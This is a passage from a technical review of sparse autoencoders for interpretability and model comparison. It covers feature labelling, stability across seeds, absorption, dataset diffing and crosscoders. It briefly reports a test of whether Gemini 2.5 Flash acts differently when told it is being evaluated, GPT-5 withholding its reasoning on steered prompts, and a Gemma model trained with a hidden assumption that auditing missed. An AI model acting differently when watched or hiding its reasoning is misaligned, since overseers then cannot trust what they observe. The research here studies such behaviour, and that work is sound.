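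Relabelling every feature is rarely necessary. Jiang and colleagues measured the F1 of the original labels on chatbot answers, biology abstracts and a mixed collection of text, and found similar scores on all three. They tested only features active in more than 10% of the texts, so labels for rarer features may score lower. When comparing models, they used the SAE to find the 200 features that differed most and relabelled only those.

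Some features have no useful label. EleutherAI describes one that was active on a jumble of punctuation and function words and made the model more likely to write "she" or "her" next. Such a feature may interest someone studying the model, but it reveals little about the text. A low F1 for every candidate label is a good reason to drop a feature.

Features can also be missing because the provider removed them. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and think this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful ones. Some features for offensive language remained, but a researcher searching training data for dangerous material could still find nothing because the relevant feature is gone. Goodfire's service also accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so longer documents would need splitting, and the reader model would process each piece without the earlier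 context.

Labelling a full dictionary used to be expensive. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of labelling a million features at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most projects need far fewer labels. Movva and colleagues labelled 20 features for the speeches in Congress, and most of the $1.29 cost came from checking the candidate labels. Without the check, the cost fell to $0.15, and the number of statistically significant hypotheses fell from 15 to 14 out of 20.

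The number of tokens needed to read the texts depends on the amount of text, while the number needed for labelling depends on how many features there are. In the largest comparison by Jiang and colleagues, Llama processed 6.3 million tokens, and the model that wrote and summarised the labels used 1.1 million. In their smallest comparison, labelling took slightly more tokens than reading.

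## Checking that the features are real and stable

A feature with an accurate label can still be an accident of training. Another SAE trained on the same data might not have that feature, or might divide up the same texts differently. This happens often enough that researchers should check any single feature before relying on it.

### Recovering known features

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model represents, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from a known list of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each one the correct dictionary size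 and number of active features.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true features, and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most features, because a few common features account for much of the feature activity. With the frequencies used in this test, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all feature occurrences. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were common ones.

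Even when every feature was equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it sets a strict limit for each activation, but they doubt that this advantage carries over to real models. The test also treats features as independent, whereas real concepts tend to occur together.

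An SAE is much more likely to lack a feature for a rare concept than for a common one, which is the main lesson for someone looking for patterns in text.

### Partly random SAEs

For real activations there is no list of true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how well an SAE does if part of it stays random. They trained three such baselines:

- Frozen decoder. The feature directions stay random, and training adjusts the encoder.
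- Soft-frozen decoder. The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which means staying within about 37 degrees of it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- Frozen encoder. The encoder's directions stay random, so training cannot choose what each feature responds to. It adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

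In the main results, the frozen SAEs scored close to the trained ones on three tests, which looks damaging for SAEs. On interpretability, the frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. This test measures how accurately GPT-4o mini can use a feature's label to predict whether the feature is active. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing feature strengths can alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, an edit might aim to make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

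However, no single baseline achieved all these scores. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

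The headline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of fully aligning with a given real feature, but partial alignment may be enough to do well on these tests.

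The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for describing text, because labels and counts depend on when a feature is active, not on its decoder direction. It was clearly worse than a trained SAE. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5.

The editing test seems to be a poor measure in some settings. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance level on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

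So training does improve SAEs, but a high score on one of these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features. A better measure is how far the SAE beats a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They did not test crosscoders, which have their own artefacts.

A related baseline is an SAE trained on a language model with random weights. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs for a trained model generally scored significantly higher than this baseline, with one exception among their measures. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another study in which SAEs for trained and random models had similar average scores in several settings.

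### Features that change from one run to the next

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs for Pythia 160M on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each of the 32,768 features in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

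SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn different features if their random starting weights differ. Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs shared only 42% of their features in one comparison, and 30% in another that used SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

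Unmatched features tended to have less accurate labels, but many were still meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other SAE was active on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A researcher who trained only the second SAE could easily have missed the citation feature.

Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. But TopK SAEs did best at recovering known features in the artificial test, so no design is clearly the safest.

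More data also helps, though slowly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of text and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of features that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's standard.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
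| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so measuring it doesn't show that the features are still changing. When a pair falls short of the standard, its two features can have quite different meanings. In one such pair, the smaller SAE's feature was for medical topics, particularly cancer, while the reference feature was for mathematical expressions and code.

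These figures may even overstate how stable the features are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. Independent runs would probably agree less.

Some of the instability may be harmless. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. As a group, these features also occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Two SAEs might therefore capture the same information but divide it into different features.

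SAEs trained on embeddings of whole texts appear to be more stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of nine sizes on two large embedding models. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. When the SAEs were trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard statistical alternative.

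They explain this with the theory that an SAE first learns the most common features in its data and adds rarer ones as it grows. This fits the artificial test, where SAEs recovered mainly common features. It also broadly fits Paulo and Belrose's results, in which the most common features were the most likely to recur in every run, although some unmatched features were common too.

### Splitting and absorption

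A larger SAE may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is known as feature splitting. Splitting does little harm if the narrow features have good labels. A related problem, feature absorption, is harder to notice because the broad feature remains but is no longer active on cases that a narrower feature covers.

Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the SAE can activate one fewer feature by including the "starts with S" information in the direction for "short" and leaving the broad feature off. The same incentive exists whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The broad feature may then be active on 95% of the cases it should cover and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

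Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found a more extreme case with the letter A. The table shows how often features in two of their SAEs were active on text with each prefix.

| Dictionary size | Feature | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Starts with "a" | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "a" | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "ab" | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "ap" | 0% | 89% | 0% |
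| 2,048 | Starts with "as" | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the larger SAE, the broad feature misses most of the words that have a feature of their own. Its performance recovered in the largest SAEs. It also stopped declining when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that the limit on active features had been too tight. Increasing size alone may not solve absorption in token-level SAEs, though. Karvonen and colleagues found that it got worse between about 4,000 and 65,000 features for every design except Matryoshka SAEs.

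Absorption can bias a comparison between two sets of texts. Suppose an SAE has a feature for complaints, but it fails to activate on some complaints that ask for refunds because a narrower feature for refund requests activates instead. If one set contains more of these complaints, the complaint feature may understate how critical that set is.

Conversely, several features can represent one concept in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang (2026) call sharding in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. In one SAE, they found a feature active on "the" and another active on possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, but their directions were similar, and adding either one had much the same effect on the model's next word. Across more than 600 SAEs, such near-duplicates were most common among the features that account for the largest share of activation. These dominant features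 also had slightly less accurate labels than the rest.

### Features for reasoning

Even a feature that appears in every run may not represent what its label describes. Several studies have looked for reasoning features by picking those that differ most between texts with step-by-step reasoning and texts without it. But texts with reasoning also tend to use certain words and phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break this down". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or only to the wording.

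They took the 100 features that differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. This range includes small effects and is based on whichever way of inserting the words worked best. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

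The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each feature detected and to try to write counterexamples, either text without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or "We are given".

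This standard is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that tracked reasoning most of the time could still fail. The results also don't rule out that many features together represent reasoning. But they show that a large difference between two sets of texts is not enough to justify a label like "reasoning".

Ma and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty favours recurring words over the parts of reasoning that vary. Suppose that reasoning adds one component of strength 1 for a recurring word, and 100 components of strength 0.1 for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. Both parts have the same total squared length. If the directions are at right angles and λ is 0.4, the best code reduces every strength by 0.2 and sets any strength below 0.2 to zero. The recurring word's component then has a strength of 0.8, and the other 100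 are zero. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, but they offer this as a simplified model, not a full account of how SAEs train.

### Can later checks make up for bad features?

These problems may matter less when researchers use an SAE only to generate hypotheses and then test them without it. Suppose a feature that seems to represent reasoning appears more often in one model's answers than in another's, but it actually tracks phrases like "let's break this down". If a person or a language model then judges each answer for reasoning and finds no difference, the researchers have wasted some effort but have not drawn a false conclusion.

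This argument works well for most of the problems above. If the concept a feature suggested holds up on new texts, it doesn't matter whether the feature would appear in another run. Absorption can distort a feature's counts, but it doesn't affect the counts of a judge who checks every text for the broad concept.

This check can still confirm false differences. If a researcher tests 200 concepts that reflect no real difference at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will pass by chance. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.025%. The judge can also be systematically wrong. If it tends to rate longer answers as more empathetic, and one model writes longer answers, it will confirm a difference in empathy that may not exist.

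Bad features can also make researchers miss discoveries. If a researcher can check only 20 concepts and half of the SAE's suggestions are bad, ten checks will be wasted while other real concepts go untested.

Checking features also cannot recover a concept that the SAE missed. In the artificial test, three of the four SAEs missed over 90% of the features, and a researcher could not have known this from their output. If an SAE finds no difference in flattery between two models, there may be no difference, or the SAE may have no usable feature for flattery. The researcher can test for flattery directly, but only after thinking of it, and the SAE was supposed to remove the need to think of concepts in advance. Even when each finding from an SAE is reliable, the findings together are therefore not a complete account of the data.

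Finally, checking features against texts can support claims about the texts, but it cannot show that a language model uses a concept to produce its answers. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that data on when a feature is active do not in general determine what would happen if someone changed it. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature most strongly associated with such answers barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. More generally, when Guo and colleagues used associations to predict whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer, they were right only 17–35% of the time.

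### Checks to run

Some of these checks need only the texts and a language model, while others mean training another SAE.

- Test each concept on new texts without the SAE. Decide on the definition and the significance threshold beforehand, and allow for the number of concepts tested.
- Try to break the label. Insert the feature's strongest words into unrelated texts, and paraphrase the texts that activate it. If the feature follows the words and not the meaning, rewrite the label to describe the wording. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected texts that activate the feature.
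- Look for absorption. Ask a language model which texts in a sample fit the label, and read those on which the feature is inactive. If the same narrower feature is active on many of them, count the two together.
- Look for duplicates among the strongest features. Pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 may represent one concept, so read their texts side by side before reporting them as separate findings.
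- Plant a known difference. Add a few texts with an unusual property to one collection and see whether the SAE finds it. Repeating this with fewer texts gives a rough idea of how rare a concept can be before the SAE misses it.
- Train a second SAE with a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that simply taking each feature's nearest neighbour in the other SAE gives almost the same matches as one-to-one pairing. Concepts that appear in only one run are still worth testing, but a large number of them suggests that further runs would find more. Comparing two SAEs from Gemma Scope is not a fair test of this, because Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that they had all started from the same seed.
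- Train a frozen baseline on the same data. For work on texts, the frozen encoder is the most useful of the three. Put its features through the same labelling and checking, then count how many concepts survive. If the trained SAE does not produce clearly more, its training has added little.
- For claims about a model, change the feature and measure the effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many features matched across seeds pass a test of their effect on the output, since similar directions do not guarantee similar effects.

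## Comparing models by their outputs

Most tests of language models measure something chosen in advance, such as skill at mathematics or willingness to answer dangerous questions, so they can miss differences that nobody expected. Dataset diffing looks for such differences by comparing two sets of texts and listing the concepts that are more common in one than in the other. If the texts are two models' answers to the same prompts, the list describes how the models differ. The method requires only the answers, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

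### The procedure

Jiang and colleagues compare models in seven steps.

1. Send the same prompts to every model. They used 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.
2. Run all the answers through one reader model and its SAE. A feature then has the same meaning whichever model wrote the answer.
3. For each feature, calculate the share of each model's answers in which it is active on at least one token.
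4. Subtract the shares. With more than two models, choose one as the target and subtract the highest share among the others.
5. Take up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring differences below 3 percentage points, and relabel them using the answers.
6. Ask a language model to merge the labels into at most ten hypotheses, each describing a kind of answer.
7. Have a second language model, the judge, decide whether each answer fits each hypothesis. Subtract the shares again, and keep hypotheses with a difference of more than 1 point.

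The table shows step 4 for three models, with invented numbers. Model A is the target.

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C | A minus the higher of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers further help | 62% | 30% | 21% | +32 |
| Gives a warning | 35% | 20% | 33% | +2 |
| Uses a table | 18% | 41% | 12% | −23 |

Only the first feature goes on to step 5. Model A gives warnings much more often than B but hardly more often than C, so warnings aren't distinctive of A. The −23 for tables means that B uses many of them, which would show up if B were the target. It doesn't mean that A rarely uses tables, because C uses even fewer.

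Suppose the new label for the first feature is "ends by asking what the user wants next", and the judge finds this in 50% of A's answers, 31% of B's and 24% of C's. The reported difference is then 19 points instead of 32, because the feature was also active on answers that don't fit the label.

### Tests with known differences

Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on texts whose differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from each genre with 500 descriptions from other genres. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones, such as casual or organised, and compared each version with the originals. GPT-5 then took the five features that differed most and rated their match to the true genre or tone as 1 (same meaning), 0.5 (related) or 0 (unrelated). The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

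Some matches were indirect. For example, the top feature for the "organised" tone had a label about transitions between questions and answers in educational material, and GPT-5 rated that label as related.

A much simpler method did as well or better. When the researchers gave GPT-5 both sets of texts and asked it to state the main difference in one sentence, it scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. These are easy cases, since nearly every text in one set differs from the other set in the same way. The results show that the SAE can find a large difference, but not that an SAE is necessary for this.

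### Grok-4 and other models

Jiang and colleagues then compared ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, using three of them in turn as the target. Their main finding was that Grok-4, from xAI, clarifies ambiguities 20 points more often than any of the other nine and invites further interaction 46 points more often. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton, and asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket, answered it under several readings and asked for more context.

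The 20-point figure is a loose summary. The full list of hypotheses gives a difference of 45.6 points for asking for more context to clarify what the user wants. The two hypotheses with differences of about 20 points concern disclaimers and admitting a possible misunderstanding.

The other two targets also had distinctive traits. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used tables 38 points more often than any other model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 51 points more likely to open with a phrase like "Of course!". GPT-OSS-120B's answers also contained garbled characters 35 points more often. The garbled characters could come from how the answers were collected or stored, so it is worth checking the raw text before attributing the problem to the model.

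Another comparison was between the language model Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-Next, a version of it fine-tuned to work with images as well as text. LLaVA-Next's answers contained stray words such as "everybody" or "nobody" 8.6 points more often than Vicuna's, and were sarcastic 5 points more often. In one answer, LLaVA-Next declined a sexual request and then added "nobody likes a dirty talker".

The researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding problems, with and without a note that it was being evaluated. With the note, it was 23 percentage points more likely to begin by stating the problem's objective. But a note that it was deployed in production had similar effects, including an 18-point rise in answers that broke the problem into steps. The results therefore don't show that the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Showing this would require comparing the two notes with each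 other.

### Five generations of OpenAI models

To find trends over time, Jiang and colleagues collected answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept the features whose share rose with every release, ranked them by the total rise from the first model to the last, relabelled the top 50 and had a judge check the resulting hypotheses.

Answers increasingly acknowledged trade-offs and criticisms, used list-like layouts and contained hyphenated compound words. Offers of personalised follow-up began to appear with GPT-4.1. In a separate check with 185 role-play prompts, newer models were more likely to describe objects as if they were alive, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

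Requiring a feature to rise with every release is a weak filter when there are so many features. Five different numbers in random order are ascending 1 time in 120, so about 500 of the 61,521 labelled features could pass by chance. The size of the rise and the judge's check are better evidence. The filter also removes any habit that peaked in a middle release, such as GPT-4o, and then declined.

### Comparison with language models

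An alternative is to have a language model read the answers and describe the differences. Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of this. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the models' answers to each prompt and listed what was unique to the target model. One version then summarised these lists, and the other grouped similar items. The table shows the largest difference each method found, in percentage points, as measured by the judge.

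| Target | SAE | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help, 46 | Anticipates needs or ambiguities, 18 | Invites further interaction, 46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Tables, 38 | Short summary sections, 17 | Tables, 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with "Of course!" or similar, 51 | Extended analogies, 8 | Friendly opening remarks, 13 |
| LLaVA-Next | Appeals to common knowledge, 16 | Informal or opinionated tone, 7 | Informal or suggestive tone, 5 |

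On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences between models than those from either alternative. More of the SAE's hypotheses also passed the judge's check when many models were compared, but pass rates were similar with only two models. Clustering found much the same main difference as the SAE for Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B. The SAE's clearest advantage was on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where its hypothesis was more specific.

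A larger difference is not always a more important one. For LLaVA-Next, the summarising method reported faulty reasoning (5 points) and factual errors (2 points). Someone deciding whether to use the model would probably care more about these problems than about stray words.

The SAE was also cheaper. The table shows how many million tokens each method processed to generate its hypotheses.

| Comparison | SAE | Summarising | Clustering |
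|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets, each against nine other models | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without each note | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The alternatives therefore use roughly two to eight times as many tokens. The gap is widest with many models because the language model has to read all the answers again for each new target, while the SAE does not. Token counts are only a rough guide to price, since the price per token varies between models. These totals also exclude the tokens used by the judge. Checking ten hypotheses on 1,000 answers from each of ten models takes 100,000 judgements, whichever method produced the hypotheses.

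Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran a closer test of the two approaches. They criticise the difference in frequency as a measure because it combines how often a hypothesis applies to either answer in a pair (f) with how often it then points to the correct model (a). The difference is f × (2a − 1), so a habit that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, the same as one that appears in every pair and is right 55% of the time. They report f and a separately, using 500 prompts not used to generate the hypotheses.

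By these measures, an improved version of the clustering method did about as well as the SAE. The hypotheses differed mainly in how specific they were. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer preview used tables to organise information, while the SAE's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in Markdown. A direct count supported both, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The SAE's hypotheses explicitly included an increase in mathematical notation, which the language model's only hinted at. But in a test on a fine-tuned Qwen model, only the language model's hypotheses included the drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

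In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) also found that the most informative features can be very narrow. They used SAE features to distinguish human peer reviews of scientific papers from AI-written ones. One feature, active on colons after bold headings, appeared in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Another, active on the word "thorough", was typical of Llama 3.1 70B. Human reviewers were more likely to start sentences with "I" and to use the word "seems".

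Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time, the setting in which Jiang and colleagues had also found the smallest advantage for SAEs. For a single pair, it makes sense to start with a language model and add an SAE if small details of wording or format matter. The case for using an SAE is stronger when there are many models to compare, mainly because it costs less.

### BehaviorBox

Models also differ in how well they predict existing text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words that come next. But perplexity is an average over a whole collection, so it doesn't show which kinds of text a model predicts well. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses an SAE to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than another.

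The method represents each word in its context by 770 numbers. The first 768 come from the model Longformer and represent the word's meaning and use. The last two are the probabilities that the two compared models gave to the word. An SAE with 3,000 features is then trained on these vectors, so a feature can represent words that are used in similar ways and that one model predicts better than the other.

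The two probabilities are only two of the vector's 770 numbers, so they would normally have little effect on the reconstruction error, and the SAE could ignore them. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scale them up until they account for 70% of the vector's magnitude. At much higher weights, features tended to group words by the gap in probability, whatever their meaning. At 90%, about 60% of the features were never active.

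For each feature, the researchers collect up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly. They keep the feature if the median gap between the two probabilities is above 0.1 or the median gap between their natural logarithms is above 1 (a ratio of at least 2.7). The second rule catches rare words. For example, probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005 are only 0.0015 apart, but one is four times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labels the features, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

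They applied this to about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection that includes web pages, books, code and academic papers. The table shows some of the results for OLMo 2, a family of open models. DPO trains a model using people's preferences between answers.

| Models compared | Perplexity | First model better at | Second model better at |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and 13B | 9.80 and 8.76 | Notes about original illustrations in HTML files | Double commas in church registers, stage directions, "wood" as a spelling of "would" |
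| OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO | 9.80 and 12.76 | "Genus" in descriptions of fish, "said" after dialogue | Set phrases such as "have a word with" |
| OLMo 2 7B and Llama 2 7B | 9.80 and 9.86 | HTML line breaks, spaces between sentences | Tabs, opening quotation marks |

DPO made the model worse at predicting text overall but better at predicting some conversational phrases. OLMo 2 and Llama 2 had almost the same perplexity, but comparing them produced the most features. Many of these features concerned spaces, tabs and punctuation, and some may reflect differences in how the two models split text into tokens. There were also fewer distinct differences than features. For example, four of the five features on which the smaller OLMo 2 model did better were about the same note on illustrations.

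Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether a model writes more of what it predicts well. They had the 13B versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 each write 500 texts without a prompt, and counted eight words or symbols taken from the features. Six were significantly more common in the expected model's texts at the 5% level. Three remain significant if the threshold is divided by eight to correct for running eight tests: tabs and "https" for Llama 2, and commas for OLMo 2.

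BehaviorBox needs the probabilities that each model assigns to existing text, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only answers. As with other SAEs, the features varied with the random starting weights, so the researchers suggest combining features from several runs.

### Image sets

The same approach works for images. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. It measures how much the distribution of each feature's strengths differs between two sets of images, then labels the features that differ most with the words closest to them in CLIP's space.

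In the main test, both sets might contain dog photographs, with some photographs of surfboards in one set and some of motorcycles in the other. These distinctive images made up about 5% to 50% of a set. Each method's score measured how similar its description was to the true object, with a maximum of 1. The SAE method scored 0.55, using the best of its top five features. VisDiff, which captions a sample of images and has a language model compare the captions, scored 0.30. It also took 5.4 hours, compared with just under one hour for the SAE method. VisDiff tended to do worse as the distinctive images became rarer, probably because its sample could miss them, while the SAE method showed no such pattern.

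The SAE had no suitable feature for some objects. To cover these, Flora and colleagues trained a small classifier to find the ten images most typical of each set, then had other models caption them and describe the difference between the sets. Combining this method with the SAE raised the score to 0.68. A similar combination might help with text.

### Limits

All these comparisons depend on the prompts used. In one test, Kempf and colleagues used a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method discovered this from the model's responses to 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. Few of the prompts called for a response that would reveal the assumption, and the model never stated it. Prompts about clothes or health might have worked better, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for.

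The results also depend on the reader model and its SAE. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the tests on genres and tones with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they got notably worse results, although an SAE with 65,000 features did better than one with 16,000.

The judge's errors can hide real differences. Suppose that it detects a property in 80% of the answers that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. If 50% of one model's answers and 20% of another's have the property, the judge will report it in 45% and 24%, reducing a 30-point difference to 21 points. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers.

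Small differences may also be due to chance. If half of each model's 1,000 answers have a property, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a threshold of 1 point is too low to rule out chance. Testing hypotheses on the answers they came from makes this worse, because the largest of thousands of differences are likely to be partly due to chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which a language model proposes differences from about 20 pairs of answers and a blind test then checks each one on answers to different prompts.

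Finally, a difference in outputs doesn't reveal its cause. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on 300 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tried to steer the model's behaviour and the other didn't. On 99 of 100 steered prompts of one kind, GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld its reasoning, which the other five models never did. Jalal-Kamali could look for an internal cause only in Llama, the one model with public weights. Adding a particular direction to Llama's activations raised the rate of the behaviour under study from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut the natural rate by more than half. Outside researchers can't run the same experiment on GPT-5 because they don't have access to its activations.

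## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original from the inside

When researchers have the weights of both models, they can compare activations instead of guessing from the models' answers why they differ. This is easiest when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. For example, companies usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. The two models have the same layers and split text into the same tokens, so each token has a matching pair of activations. Fine-tuning also uses far less computing power than the original training, so there should be less to explain in the difference between the two models than in a whole model.

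Training a separate SAE on each model and comparing the dictionaries would not work well, because the random seed alone can change more than half of the features.

### The crosscoder

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the crosscoder in 2024. It learns a single dictionary for both models. For each token, the encoder reads both activations and produces one list of feature strengths, z. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from this list:

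x′(base) = D(base) z + c(base)

x′(chat) = D(chat) z + c(chat)

Each feature therefore has one strength but two decoder vectors. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base vector to almost nothing. The relative norm measures this by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two)

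A relative norm of 0 means that the feature belongs only to the base model, 1 means that it belongs only to the chat model, and 0.5 means that its vectors in the two models are equally long. If the chat vector has a length of 2.0 and the base vector 0.1, the relative norm is ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls a feature chat-only if its relative norm is at least 0.9, which means that the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector. It calls a feature shared if its relative norm is between 0.4 and 0.6.

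The relative norm ignores direction, so a feature can score 0.5 even if its two vectors point in different directions. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure the angle between the vectors. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, they compare six ways of training small models on people's preferences. They report that DPO rotated features the models shared, while a method called ORPO weakened features related to preferences. But ORPO also cut one Llama model's average score on a standard chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weakened features may partly reflect damage to the model rather than the effect of ORPO when it works properly.

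### How a shared concept can look new

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty. It multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of the lengths of its two vectors, adds up these products and multiplies the total by λ. Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only.

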